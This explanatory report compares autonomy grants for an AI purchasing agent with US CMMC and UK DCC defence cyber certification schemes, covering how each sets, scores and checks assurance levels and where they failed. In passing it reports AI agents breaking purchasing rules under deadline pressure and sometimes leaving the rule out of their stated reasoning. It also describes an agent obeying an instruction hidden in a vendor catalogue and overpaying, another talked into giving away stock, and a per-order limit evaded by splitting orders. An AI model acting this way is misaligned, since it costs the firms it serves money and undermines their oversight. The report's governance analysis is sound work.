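# Tying Assurance Levels for AI Agents to the Autonomy They Are Granted

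## What does it mean to tie assurance to autonomy?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment system. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system or an organisation is true. Tying assurance to autonomy means that the more an agent may do without a person taking part, the stronger the evidence its owner must produce that it will behave well and that somebody would catch it if it did not.

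Defence ministries already treat their suppliers in roughly this way. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) sorts contractors into three levels and the UK's Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) into four, with heavier demands at the top. Companies now face a similar choice about AI agents. In July 2026, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reported that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and processing purchase orders while firms worked out how much authority to give them. The British defence laboratory Dstl had explained the underlying intuition in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), writing that even with trustworthy systems, "we wouldn’t let them do just anything, without any form of supervision".

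### Capability, autonomy, authority and severity

An AI model on its own only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding tools and code that lets the model call them, keep notes and plan its next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists online purchases among the tasks that such agents already automate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that harm from a chatbot often occurs when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

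People who ask how autonomous an agent is may mean any of four things. One is its capability, or what it can do, such as read a parts list, compare quotes, or fill in an order correctly. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

An agent's autonomy is how far its owner has set it up to act without a person taking part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also describe an agent that is highly autonomous because it runs all day in the background unsupervised, even though its only tool is a calculator and it can do almost nothing.

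Delegated authority is what the owner permits the agent to do and to commit others to, including its access to systems and its spending limits. Ordinary computer permissions express this crudely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a standard permission such as "files.read" does not specify the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or who may receive them. Similarly, a permission to send purchase orders does not specify which suppliers the agent may use, for which project or until when. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still do something nobody wanted.

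Severity is how bad the agent's errors could be. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Price is a poor measure of any of these. At a defence supplier, £300 of wrong-grade bolts that end up in an aircraft can do more damage than £9,000 of unwanted laptops, which the company can return. If the agent sends a controlled drawing with a request for quotes, nobody can undo the disclosure.

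A group at ExxonMobil has built its internal rules on the gap between what an agent can do and what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare an agent to an employee who could easily do a job alone but still needs a signature. They describe two agents that the company deliberately holds below their capability:

- The more capable agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole repair unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential steps, because a bad repair job can corrupt other data downstream.
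- The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, since nobody can easily undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

Zheng and colleagues offer no figures on whether these restrictions prevented any errors, so the cases illustrate the distinction without testing it.

### One purchasing agent, four grants of authority

Suppose a defence supplier sets up an agent to buy materials, then changes only the autonomy it grants the agent. The AI model, the stock records and the agent's capability stay the same.

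| Grant | What the agent may do | When a person looks | What it can commit before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draft orders | Before sending each order | Nothing |
| B | Send each order once a person approves it | Before each order goes out | Nothing, if the approval step holds |
| C | Send orders up to £10,000 alone and report afterwards | On reading the report | £10,000 times the number of orders since the last reading |
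| D | Spend a monthly budget alone | When reviewing the budget | The month's budget, plus any longer obligations it signs |

The ordering agent in *Flowr* (2026), a system for large supermarket chains, does the sort of work Grant A covers. It turns stock levels and demand forecasts into draft purchase orders for a person to review. Errors under this grant amount to bad advice, and they can be surprisingly frequent even though the grant looks harmless. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) put twelve models in the role of a company's purchasing chatbot. The chatbot's instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and it had to choose among five vendors. Three had no environmental certificate and charged about $3,000, while the two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800 and delivered more slowly.

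Across several wordings of the rule and several sizes of fine, the share of answers that picked a certified vendor ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. When an employee cited a deadline and the instructions stated the rule neutrally with a small and unlikely fine, every model fell to 9% or below. But one of the wordings told the chatbot that it could still use any vendor, and most of the models were open-weight ones that firms pick for cost or control, not the strongest of 2026. Under a plain command with no fine mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Still, real purchasing departments have deadlines, and at grant A only the buyer who reads the draft can stop a noncompliant recommendation from becoming an order.

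At grant B the agent can send an order once a person approves it, so an error has to get past that person, which is easier than it sounds. In November 2026 an investor received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, the agent had put four cartons in the online cart and the investor had checked out himself. Extra eggs are easy to spot, but other errors are harder to see. *Anchor* (2026) records a test in which the model GPT-5.5 worked out that existing stock covered the only order it should accept, and then created a purchase order anyway. This is a single trial, but an approver would see a normal supplier, a normal price and no sign on the form that the goods were already in stock.

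Grant B also depends on who decides which orders need a signature. If the agent decides, it may wrongly let an order through without one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want system designers or operators to decide when a person must approve.

Under grant C, nobody sees an order until after it has been placed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a very similar case, in which a manufacturer's agent may reorder consumables up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor hides an instruction in its catalogue page telling any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, all within the limit. With a £10,000 limit, forty orders at the maximum would commit £400,000, of which about £67,000 would be overpayment. A per-order limit doesn't restrict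 total spending, and an agent can get around it by splitting a £27,000 purchase into three orders of £9,000.

Reporting afterwards helps the firm learn what happened, but does not by itself get the money back. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show, if somebody disputes a transaction, what information each party had. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) complains that such records do not help when an agent buys something its owner never approved.

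With a monthly budget, grant D, the agent also decides how large each order is and how to divide the money among suppliers. Suppliers can then try to persuade the agent over many exchanges. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a shop-running agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A monthly budget also doesn't limit obligations that fall due later, such as a three-year exclusive contract that might cost little in its first month. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design that sends such a contract to the procurement director but lets routine reorders proceed without the director. The design also lowers the agent's spending threshold when certain patterns appear over a quarter, such as unusually narrow margins with new suppliers.

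Wide access makes all this worse. PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that an agent with email, procurement and payment access can hold, under a single identity, duties that firms normally split among several people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker could take over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on, inherit the agent's access, then change contracts and approve payments. The logs would look legitimate because a trusted agent took these actions.

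Each grant from A to D lets more decisions take effect before a person has looked at them, but the money at risk does not always increase. If the monthly budget is £200,000, for example, grant D exposes the firm to less direct spending than forty maximum-size orders under grant C.

### Doing more and proving more

The *Glossary of Terms* from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes AI assurance as the product of practices that can give "justified confidence" that a system works as claimed. Higher levels in an assurance scheme can therefore increase two separate requirements, what the owner must do and how strongly the owner must prove it.

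Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, lists the functions a product must perform, such as checking passwords, separately from how rigorously an evaluator must examine them. A scale of seven levels sets that rigor. At the lowest level, the evaluator tests the product against its specification and searches public sources for known weaknesses, at low cost and without the developer's help. The highest level requires formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about the design. Two firewalls with identical functions can be evaluated at different levels. The standard presents the scale as a balance between the assurance gained and the cost and feasibility of getting it, so a higher level is not automatically the better choice.

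Suppose the purchasing agent must never send an order above £10,000 on its own. The supplier could offer weak proof that the agent meets this requirement by just saying that it does. It could offer stronger proof by showing an inspector the payment system's settings, or by hiring testers to spend a week trying to get a £15,000 order through. The requirement is the same in each case. Adding a rule against split orders requires more of the supplier but doesn't strengthen the proof. If a scheme accepts the supplier's word for every requirement, the proof stays weak however many requirements it adds.

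### Evidence about the agent and evidence about its overseers

Evidence about an agent comes in two kinds, which need different tests. Alignment evidence supports the claim that the agent pursues the aims set by its principals (the people or organisation it acts for), including when nobody is watching. Oversight evidence supports the claim that people or monitoring systems would notice the agent's errors and stop them in time.

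How often a model follows rules is a poor guide to how easily people can catch its violations. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 rule-breaking chatbot answers and found that the stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of them. The omission rate did not follow the compliance ranking. Mistral Small, the second most compliant model, left the rule out in 7.4% of its violations, compared with 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, the third. A firm that chose the more compliant of these two would have chosen the one whose violations are harder to find. Even the 96% is only partial evidence of oversight, because a mention of the rule helps only if somebody reads it before the order goes out. To test whether that happens, the supplier would have to plant bad orders among good ones and count how many its buyers catch.

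The hidden instruction in the vendor's catalogue also shows how narrow alignment evidence can be. Nothing in that case suggests that the agent had aims of its own. The agent could have passed every test with honest suppliers, and the manufacturer still wouldn't have known what would happen when a supplier cheated.

How much a firm relies on each form of evidence depends on the grant. At A and B, it can rely on oversight evidence if its buyers read what they sign. At D, people see few decisions in time to stop them, so the firm has to rely on automatic monitors and the agent's own conduct.

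### The question

Should more proof be required before a supplier grants D than before it grants A? If so, how much more, and who should check it?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggested that agents which act independently "may demand more rigorous" verification and monitoring than those which follow a fixed workflow. The general principle is hard to dispute, but a scheme based only on autonomy would require more assurance for an agent that reorders stationery on its own than for one that drafts orders for flight-critical parts, even if the buyer approving those drafts had two hundred to clear by five o'clock. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead proposes basing permissions on the stakes, with standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes tasks.

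"By how much" can also mean two things. More proof might mean more of the same evidence, such as a thousand test orders instead of a hundred, or it might mean a different kind of evidence, which may not exist yet.

A self-assessment is the supplier's own statement that it meets the requirement. The supplier knows its agent best, but it also has the most to gain from a pass. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is neither the supplier nor the buyer. Feng and colleagues propose such bodies for certifying how autonomously an agent may run, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) backs third-party assurance of AI systems more generally. To assess the purchasing agent, an outside body would need access to the agent, its live permissions and the people who approve its orders.

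## How do the US and UK defence schemes set the level a supplier must meet?

In both defence schemes, an official on the buyer's side assigns the contract an assurance level before any supplier bids, and each bidder must show that it meets that level. The US official bases the level mainly on the information the contractor will handle, while the UK official bases it on the cyber risk of the work.

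### CMMC starts from the information in the contract

CMMC protects two kinds of unclassified information. Federal contract information is material that the government supplies, or a contractor produces, under a contract and that is not meant for publication, such as a delivery schedule. Controlled unclassified information is more sensitive, and law or government policy restricts who may have it. A typical example is an engineering drawing of a military part.

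eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the scheme's rule in the online edition of US federal regulations, leaves the choice of level to the Pentagon office that is buying. If the contractor's systems will handle only contract information, Level 1 is enough. Controlled information brings the contractor to Level 2 at least. Beyond that the office has to use judgment. It considers how critical the mission is, what type of technology is involved, how likely somebody is to steal the information and how much harm a security hole could do. The Pentagon generally keeps Level 3 for its most critical programmes. Contracts for nothing but off-the-shelf products are exempt, and so are very small purchases.

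| Status | What the contractor must meet | Who assesses it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2 (self) | 110 requirements | The contractor | Every three years |
| Level 2 (certified) | The same 110 requirements | An accredited outside firm | Every three years |
| Level 3 | The same 110, plus 24 more | The outside firm for the 110, then government assessors for the 24 | Every three years |

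The 15 safeguards at Level 1 are ordinary good practice, such as limiting system access to authorised users, escorting visitors and wiping disks before disposal. A contractor must meet all of them. The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the US standards institute, and add measures such as multi-factor login, vulnerability scanning and audit logs.

Level 3 is for contractors that well-funded attackers are likely to target over long periods. It adds a security operations centre that runs around the clock, an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours, and penetration tests (attempts by hired experts to break in) at least once a year. Before it can reach Level 3, a contractor needs a Level 2 certificate for the same systems from an outside firm.

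The two forms of Level 2 have the same 110 requirements, assessment procedure and scoring, but differ in how much proof they require. Common Criteria similarly separates the security a firewall must provide from the proof required. A contractor that assesses itself enters its own total in a Pentagon database and keeps the evidence for six years. When an outside firm does the assessment, the firm records a result for every assessment objective, and the contractor must also compute a digital fingerprint of each evidence file so that later changes can be detected.

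A single accreditation body, under contract to the Pentagon, authorises the outside firms, and government assessors inspect the systems where the firms keep contractors' information. These assessors may also examine any contractor that holds a CMMC status. If they find that the contractor falls short, their result overrides the existing status, whoever awarded it.

The assessment covers a set of computer systems, whoever carries it out. At Level 2, that set includes the systems that handle controlled information and the systems that protect them. A contractor can therefore keep its controlled drawings on an isolated network and leave the rest of the company out of the assessment.

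### Scoring a Level 2 assessment

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points, and the assessor subtracts points for each requirement the contractor hasn't met. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* sets the deduction at five points if failing to meet the requirement could let an attacker seriously exploit the network or steal controlled information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect.

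A contractor loses five points for failing any of 42 of the 110 requirements, three for any of another 14, and one for any of another 51. For two more, the deduction varies. The contractor loses five points if nobody has multi-factor login, but three if only remote and privileged users have it. It loses five if it has no encryption, but three if its encryption hasn't passed federal validation. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, which has no point value because the assessment can't go ahead without it. A contractor with a plan and nothing else would score −203.

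Final Level 2 status requires a contractor to meet all 110 security requirements. A contractor with a few gaps can get conditional status, which makes it eligible for contracts while it spends up to 180 days closing them. To qualify, it must score at least 88 out of 110 (80%), and each gap must be worth only one point, except unvalidated encryption, which is worth three. Six requirements cannot be among the gaps. They cover the security plan, connections to outside systems, information posted in public, visitor escorts, entry logs, and control of keys and other entry devices.

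Those last five are also Level 1 safeguards, and every other Level 1 safeguard is worth three or five points at Level 2. A contractor therefore may not postpone any of these basic safeguards, even though the pass mark alone would allow it to postpone a fifth of its security.

Suppose the defence supplier with the purchasing agent assesses itself and finds five gaps:

| Gap | Points lost | May it stay open for 180 days? |
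|---|---|---|
| Nobody scans for software vulnerabilities | 5 | No |
| Only remote and privileged users have multi-factor login | 3 | No |
| Encryption is in use but lacks federal validation | 3 | Yes |
| Screens don't lock when idle | 1 | Yes |
| Staff can reuse old passwords | 1 | Yes |

The gaps take 13 points off the supplier's score, leaving it at 97. That is nine points above the threshold, but the supplier doesn't qualify even for conditional status, because it must first fix the missing scans and the partial login control. Fixing those two would raise its score to 105 and let it bid while it works on the other three. A competitor with 22 of the permitted one-point gaps would score only 88 but qualify for conditional status immediately.

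Whoever made the original assessment (the contractor, an outside firm or the government) then has to check the open items again. If the contractor misses the 180-day deadline, its status expires. It can't win new contracts at that level until it earns a new status, and the Pentagon can use the ordinary contract remedies on work already under way.

A supplier can get a perfect score even if some of its machines don't comply. Some equipment can't be fully secured, such as a test rig that has to match hardware already in the field. The assessor counts the requirement as met if the security plan describes the exception and any measures that offset it. The same goes for a temporary fault with a documented fix in progress.

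Level 3 has 24 requirements, each worth one point. To get conditional status, a supplier must score at least 20, and seven of the requirements, including the round-the-clock operations centre, must already be met.

### Between assessments, and down the supply chain

Each year, a senior official at the contractor must affirm in the Pentagon's database that the company still meets its requirements. For a contractor with a Level 2 certificate, this may be the only formal check for three years. An earlier version of the contract rule would also have required contractors to report security lapses or changes in compliance. According to Mondaq's *DOD Issues Final DFARS Rule for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program*, the Pentagon dropped this requirement because it considered incident reports and the yearly affirmation sufficient. If a control fails in the second month and no incident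 follows, the Pentagon may not hear about it for most of a year.

A subcontractor's required level also depends on the information it receives. One that receives only contract information needs Level 1, and one that receives controlled information needs Level 2. If the main contractor needs an outside certificate for Level 2, so does any subcontractor with controlled information. If the main contractor needs Level 3, the minimum for such a subcontractor is still a Level 2 certificate, unless the Pentagon instructs otherwise for that contract.

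The Pentagon planned to introduce these requirements in four phases:

- Phase 1 started on 10 November 2025, when the contract rule described in Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025) took effect. It introduced self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2.
- Phase 2 was to add outside certification at Level 2 a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it in July 2026 and kept the self-assessments, as Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).
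- Phase 3 was to make Level 3 assessments a general condition for the contracts that call for them, from November 2027.
- Phase 4 was to extend the scheme to every applicable contract from 10 November 2028, the date given by the law firm Pillsbury.

Even under the original plan, CMMC clauses would enter a contract in the first three years only if the programme manager chose to apply them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMMC Contract Clauses Finalized*.

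### DCC starts from a risk assessment

DCC is part of a larger British system, the Cyber Security Model, now in its fourth version. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model*, the team buying the goods or services completes a risk assessment, which produces a Cyber Risk Profile for the contract, from Level 0 to Level 3. Bidders usually find the profile in the invitation to tender. Version 4 focuses on whether the supplier as a whole is secure and could keep working through an attack, whereas the previous version focused on protecting the ministry's information.

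Defence Standard 05-138, which the ministry published as Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024), lists the controls for each profile.

| Profile | Cyber risk of the contract | Controls | Base certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (Basic) | Very low | 3 | Cyber Essentials |
| Level 1 (Foundational) | Low to moderate | 101 | Cyber Essentials |
| Level 2 (Advanced) | High | 138 | Cyber Essentials Plus |
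| Level 3 (Expert) | Substantial | 143 | Cyber Essentials Plus |

Confusingly, "substantial" ranks above "high". The control counts are slightly uncertain, since IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the ministry, gives 139 for Level 2 and 144 for Level 3 in its *Defence Cyber Certification*.

Cyber Essentials is a certificate that many British firms hold, whether or not they work in defence. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials* describes it as the government's recommended minimum for organisations of all sizes. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. The Plus version adds hands-on testing by an assessor.

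The number of controls increases by far the most from Level 0 to Level 1. A Level 1 supplier needs regular risk assessments, network diagrams, visitor logs and accounts that lock after at most ten failed logins. At Level 2, the board has to direct security, critical systems need multi-factor login, and software has to keep the inventory of equipment up to date. Level 3 adds only about five controls, but they can be demanding. For example, the supplier must be able to gather intelligence about threats and use it to design and defend its systems.

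Some of the controls that start at Level 2 are about proving that the supplier's security works. The supplier must have its security validated, monitor its controls continuously, and report deficiencies to its leadership. Part of the assurance is therefore in the standard's own requirements, whereas CMMC mostly leaves it to the assessor.

The British scheme also covers more of the company. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) clarified that the controls apply across the supplier's whole legal entity to business-critical operations, meaning those whose failure would materially damage the supplier's ability to keep operating. A supplier can't satisfy the standard by securing one small network and ignoring the system that runs its factory. The supplier decides which operations are critical, but must justify its choice.

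### Two ways to show compliance in the UK

Every bidder for a contract with a Cyber Risk Profile fills in an online questionnaire about its own controls, and the ministry's system scores the answers automatically. A bidder that falls short must submit a Cyber Improvement Plan, which sets out when it will comply or why it can't. The ministry may still choose that bidder, and the plan then becomes part of the contract. The supplier repeats the questionnaire every year, around the anniversary of the award.

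DCC, which the ministry launched in May 2025, lets a supplier show the same thing through independent assessment. The supplier describes how it meets each control and provides evidence, and one of IASME's certification bodies assesses it at a single point in time. The certificate lasts three years if the supplier attests every year that it still complies. It covers contracts at its own level and below, so a Level 2 certificate covers Levels 0, 1 and 2. A supplier with several contracts must maintain the highest level any of them requires.

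The controls are already binding because the ministry writes them into its contracts, but certification is mostly not mandatory. The ministry expects Level 0 certification to become a baseline for its suppliers, but the March 2026 notice provides only that it "may require" certification in a procurement. In a second notice of the same day, *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026), the Ministry of Defence tells buyers to accept a valid certificate as full proof of compliance. Yet under the ministry's guidance on the Cyber Security Model, certificate holders, who have already been independently assessed, must still complete the entire self-assessment questionnaire until the online system can recognise certificates.

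The UK scheme also handles subcontracting differently from the American one. A company that subcontracts part of the work makes a new risk assessment for that part, which gives the subcontractor its own profile. If a drone maker hires a parts manufacturer, which hires a machine shop, the drone maker sets the manufacturer's level and the manufacturer sets the machine shop's. The level can change at each step with the risk of the work, but it also depends on the judgment of companies with an interest in keeping their suppliers' prices low.

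### How the two schemes compare

The schemes share many security controls. The Ministry of Defence's *Mapping document* matches the British standard to later revisions of the NIST publications that CMMC uses, so that suppliers can reuse their evidence. The schemes differ more in how they set and check levels.

| | CMMC | DCC and the Cyber Security Model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | The type of information, then the importance of the programme | A risk assessment of the contract |
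| What the assessor examines | Systems that handle or protect the information | Business-critical operations across the legal entity |
| What rises with the level | The requirements and the independence of the assessor | The controls, including hands-on testing from Level 2 |
| Who checks | The contractor, an outside firm or the government, depending on the level | The supplier by questionnaire, plus a certification body if it seeks a certificate |
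| What happens to gaps | Only minor ones may stay open, for at most 180 days | The supplier and the ministry agree a plan |
| When the status lapses | After one year at Level 1 and three years above it, or when gaps outlast 180 days | After three years, subject to yearly attestation |

The two schemes differ most clearly in who checks the supplier. As the stakes rise, CMMC moves from self-assessment to assessment by an outside firm and then by the government. Under DCC, a certification body assesses suppliers even at the lowest level, so a Level 0 supplier has three controls independently confirmed, while an American contractor at Level 1 attests to all 15 itself. A scheme for AI agents could copy either pattern. The American one reserves scarce independent assessors for the cases that matter most, but relies on self-assessment for everyone below that line.

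The two schemes also treat gaps differently. CMMC uses a published formula, so a contractor can work out in advance whether it will pass. A British supplier has to persuade its buyer, who can consider how serious a gap is for that contract but may also badly want the goods.

### Where an AI agent fits in

Both schemes would apply to parts of the purchasing agent's work. If the supplier holds a Level 2 CMMC certificate and the agent reads controlled drawings to request quotes, the systems the agent runs on fall within the assessment. CMMC's definition of a user includes a computer process acting on a person's behalf, so the supplier has to control the agent's access much as it controls a human buyer's.

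From Level 1 upwards, the British standard requires suppliers to give each account no more access than it needs, to separate duties between accounts and to make a named individual responsible for every service account. These rules are sensible for an agent that might otherwise have access to email, purchasing and payments under one identity.

Both schemes set rules about access to systems and data. If the agent sends a controlled drawing to an unauthorised vendor, the supplier has a compliance problem under CMMC. If it orders the wrong grade of bolt, or pays 20% too much forty times in a row, every control in both schemes may still be working as intended. An assessor would have checked that the agent's account was authorised, but would have no reason to test whether the agent buys well or whether anybody reads its orders.

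The required level also stays the same when the supplier gives the agent more freedom. Moving the agent from grant A, where it drafts orders for a person to send, to grant D, where it spends a monthly budget alone, doesn't alter the information in the American contract, so a CMMC Level 2 requirement stays at Level 2. The British profile is also tied to the contract and reflects the cyber risk that the buyer assessed before the award. The supplier could move the agent from A to D in an afternoon, partway through a three-year certificate.

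A supplier with a less autonomous agent can even face a higher level. If an agent only drafts orders but reads controlled drawings to do so, its owner must meet CMMC Level 2. A firm that handles nothing more sensitive than delivery schedules stays at Level 1, with 15 safeguards and no outside assessor, even if its agent spends a monthly budget unsupervised.

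## Where have the defence schemes failed?

The Pentagon created CMMC to check whether contractors were meeting security requirements that already applied to them. Contractors with controlled information have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2016, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they weren't doing so consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The scheme has since had problems with self-assessment, the supply of outside assessors, cost, and certificates that go out of date.

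### Suppliers overrated themselves

In January 2021, the Massachusetts defence firm MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110 under an earlier rule that used the same scoring. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the firm that its score was actually −142. According to the Justice Department, the firm didn't correct the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. A score of 104 means that a firm has missed at most six of the 110 requirements, while −142 means it has missed at least half.

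MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from firms that got it through false statements. Georgia Tech Research Corporation settled for $875,000. The security company Hive Systems points out in *Update on the CMMC Pause* that a false certification creates liability even if nobody breaks in. We can't tell from two settlements how many other scores are wrong, since the government only pursues the cases it hears about.

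Firms can also overrate themselves without meaning to. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. It admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government inspection that followed. It blames the problem partly on the fact that the IT staff who work out the score are reporting their own shortcomings to their bosses. The team that set up a purchasing agent would be in the same position if the supplier asked it to grade the agent.

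By 2026 many contractors doubted their self-assessed scores. Merrill Research surveyed 302 of them in May for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to defence contractors. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that the average score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score had fallen from 89% to 65%. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification. Even if every score was accurate, the average is well below the 88 that a contractor needs for conditional status.

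The drop in confidence might be a good sign. Outside assessments were due to start that November, so firms had a reason to look harder at their evidence, and some probably found problems. CyberSheath and Kiteworks, a secure file-sharing company that released its own survey the same week, both have a commercial interest in contractors worrying about compliance. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) considered the two surveys consistent with each other.

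### There were too few assessors

Outside assessment can correct these errors only if there are enough assessors. In December 2025, GAO counted 633 certified assessors, while the Pentagon had about 200,000 suppliers. Many suppliers don't need an outside certificate. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the IT company OSIbeyond, put the number that do at 100,000 and said roughly 1% of them had one (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*).

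| Date | Assessment firms | Certified assessors | Level 2 certificates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 92 | 633 | No figure | GAO |
| May 2026 | 103 | No figure | Roughly 1,000 | Host |
| August 2026 | Over 110 | Over 1,100 | About 2,000 | The Cyber AB |

The number of assessors grew by about three quarters in eight months, but there were still far too few. If 100,000 firms each need a new certificate every three years, assessors have to complete about 33,000 assessments a year. The rules require at least three certified assessors per assessment, so 1,100 assessors can form about 370 teams. Each team would have less than three working days per contractor to check 320 assessment objectives. If the true number of firms is half Pourkhomami's estimate of 100,000, each team would have five and a half days.

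The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to allow assessment teams of two, which would help a little. It also wants to replace the government background investigation that every assessor must pass. The investigation takes several months, yet assessors will rarely come across controlled information, and contractors' own staff handle that information without being investigated. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish, and that may have been realistic. Most contractors didn't need a certificate yet, so the 2,000 issued by August 2026 are a poor guide to how many the assessment firms could have handled.

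The Pentagon had no plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they hadn't assessed the risk because it was outside their control, and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problem, and that frequent waivers could undermine the scheme. The Pentagon agreed in March 2026 to plan for such risks, but four months later it suspended the requirement for everyone.

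### Small firms paid the most for their size

About three quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers are small businesses. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, divides their compliance costs into the assessment, preparing evidence for it, and fixing whatever is wrong.

In 2021 the Pentagon expected an assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Cyber AB considers implementing and maintaining the security requirements the most daunting cost.

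If a machine shop with annual sales of $3 million spends $600,000 on all of this over the three-year life of a certificate, the cost is $200,000 a year, or nearly 7% of its revenue. A company a hundred times larger could spend ten times as much and still use less than 1% of its revenue.

However, CMMC may not be to blame for most of what small firms spend. The 110 requirements are a decade old, so a firm that buys new software to pass its first assessment is often paying for something it should have bought years ago. *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, describes a Federal News Network investigation that raised this point in October 2026. The investigation drew on internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses to a request for comments on the scheme, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents frequently complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty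 about which information they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of assessors.

The Cyber AB had similar expenses when it prepared for its own inspection. It paid for an outside IT provider, a government-grade version of Microsoft's cloud and a practice assessment. It also wrote many policies and ran some exercises purely to satisfy the assessor, including risk assessments worded to contain the right keywords. The cost of this work does come from having to prove compliance, and The Cyber AB itself says the work did little for security.

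The Cyber AB argues that small firms can cope with the assessment because about 80% of the assessment firms are small businesses that had to pass it themselves. The comparison isn't very fair, because a company that sells cybersecurity assessments already employs the experts that a machine shop would have to hire. The Cyber AB also concedes that some of its candidates failed.

The CyberSheath survey provides better evidence. Contractors reported spending an average of $155,204 a year on compliance. About 53% thought their budget was "just right" and another 24% thought it was more than enough. These answers suggest that compliance costs aren't crushing the industry, although a survey of current contractors misses any that have already given up on defence work.

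### The Pentagon suspended outside assessment

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC, four months before it was due to start. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). It said Small Business Administration data confirmed that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defence work, but didn't state how many had left. According to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote in a memo that the scheme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry rapidly.

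*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon postponed the new phase and also told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside certification and Level 3 government assessments from open tenders as soon as practicable. Officers also had to remove them from existing contracts at the next option or routine modification. Contractors still had to assess themselves, and the Pentagon would carry out "select" inspections.

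A contractor with sensitive drawings therefore still had to meet more requirements than one with delivery schedules, but both could now win work by vouching for their own compliance. The scheme had mostly stopped requiring stronger proof for more sensitive information.

Byte Back (2026), the law firm Husch Blackwell's blog, stressed that the suspension did not change the duty to protect the information. It also noted that the timing was awkward, because on the same day American security agencies and 15 foreign partner agencies warned that Russian attackers were targeting badly configured routers at defence contractors and in other industries.

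With outside assessment gone, the main deterrent against a false score is the threat of prosecution under the False Claims Act. Jenner & Block, in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, and several other law firms warned clients that the risk of prosecution may have increased. The Cyber AB replies that contractors misreported their compliance even though the Act was already in force. Enforcement is also slow, and more than four years passed between MORSECORP's false score and its settlement.

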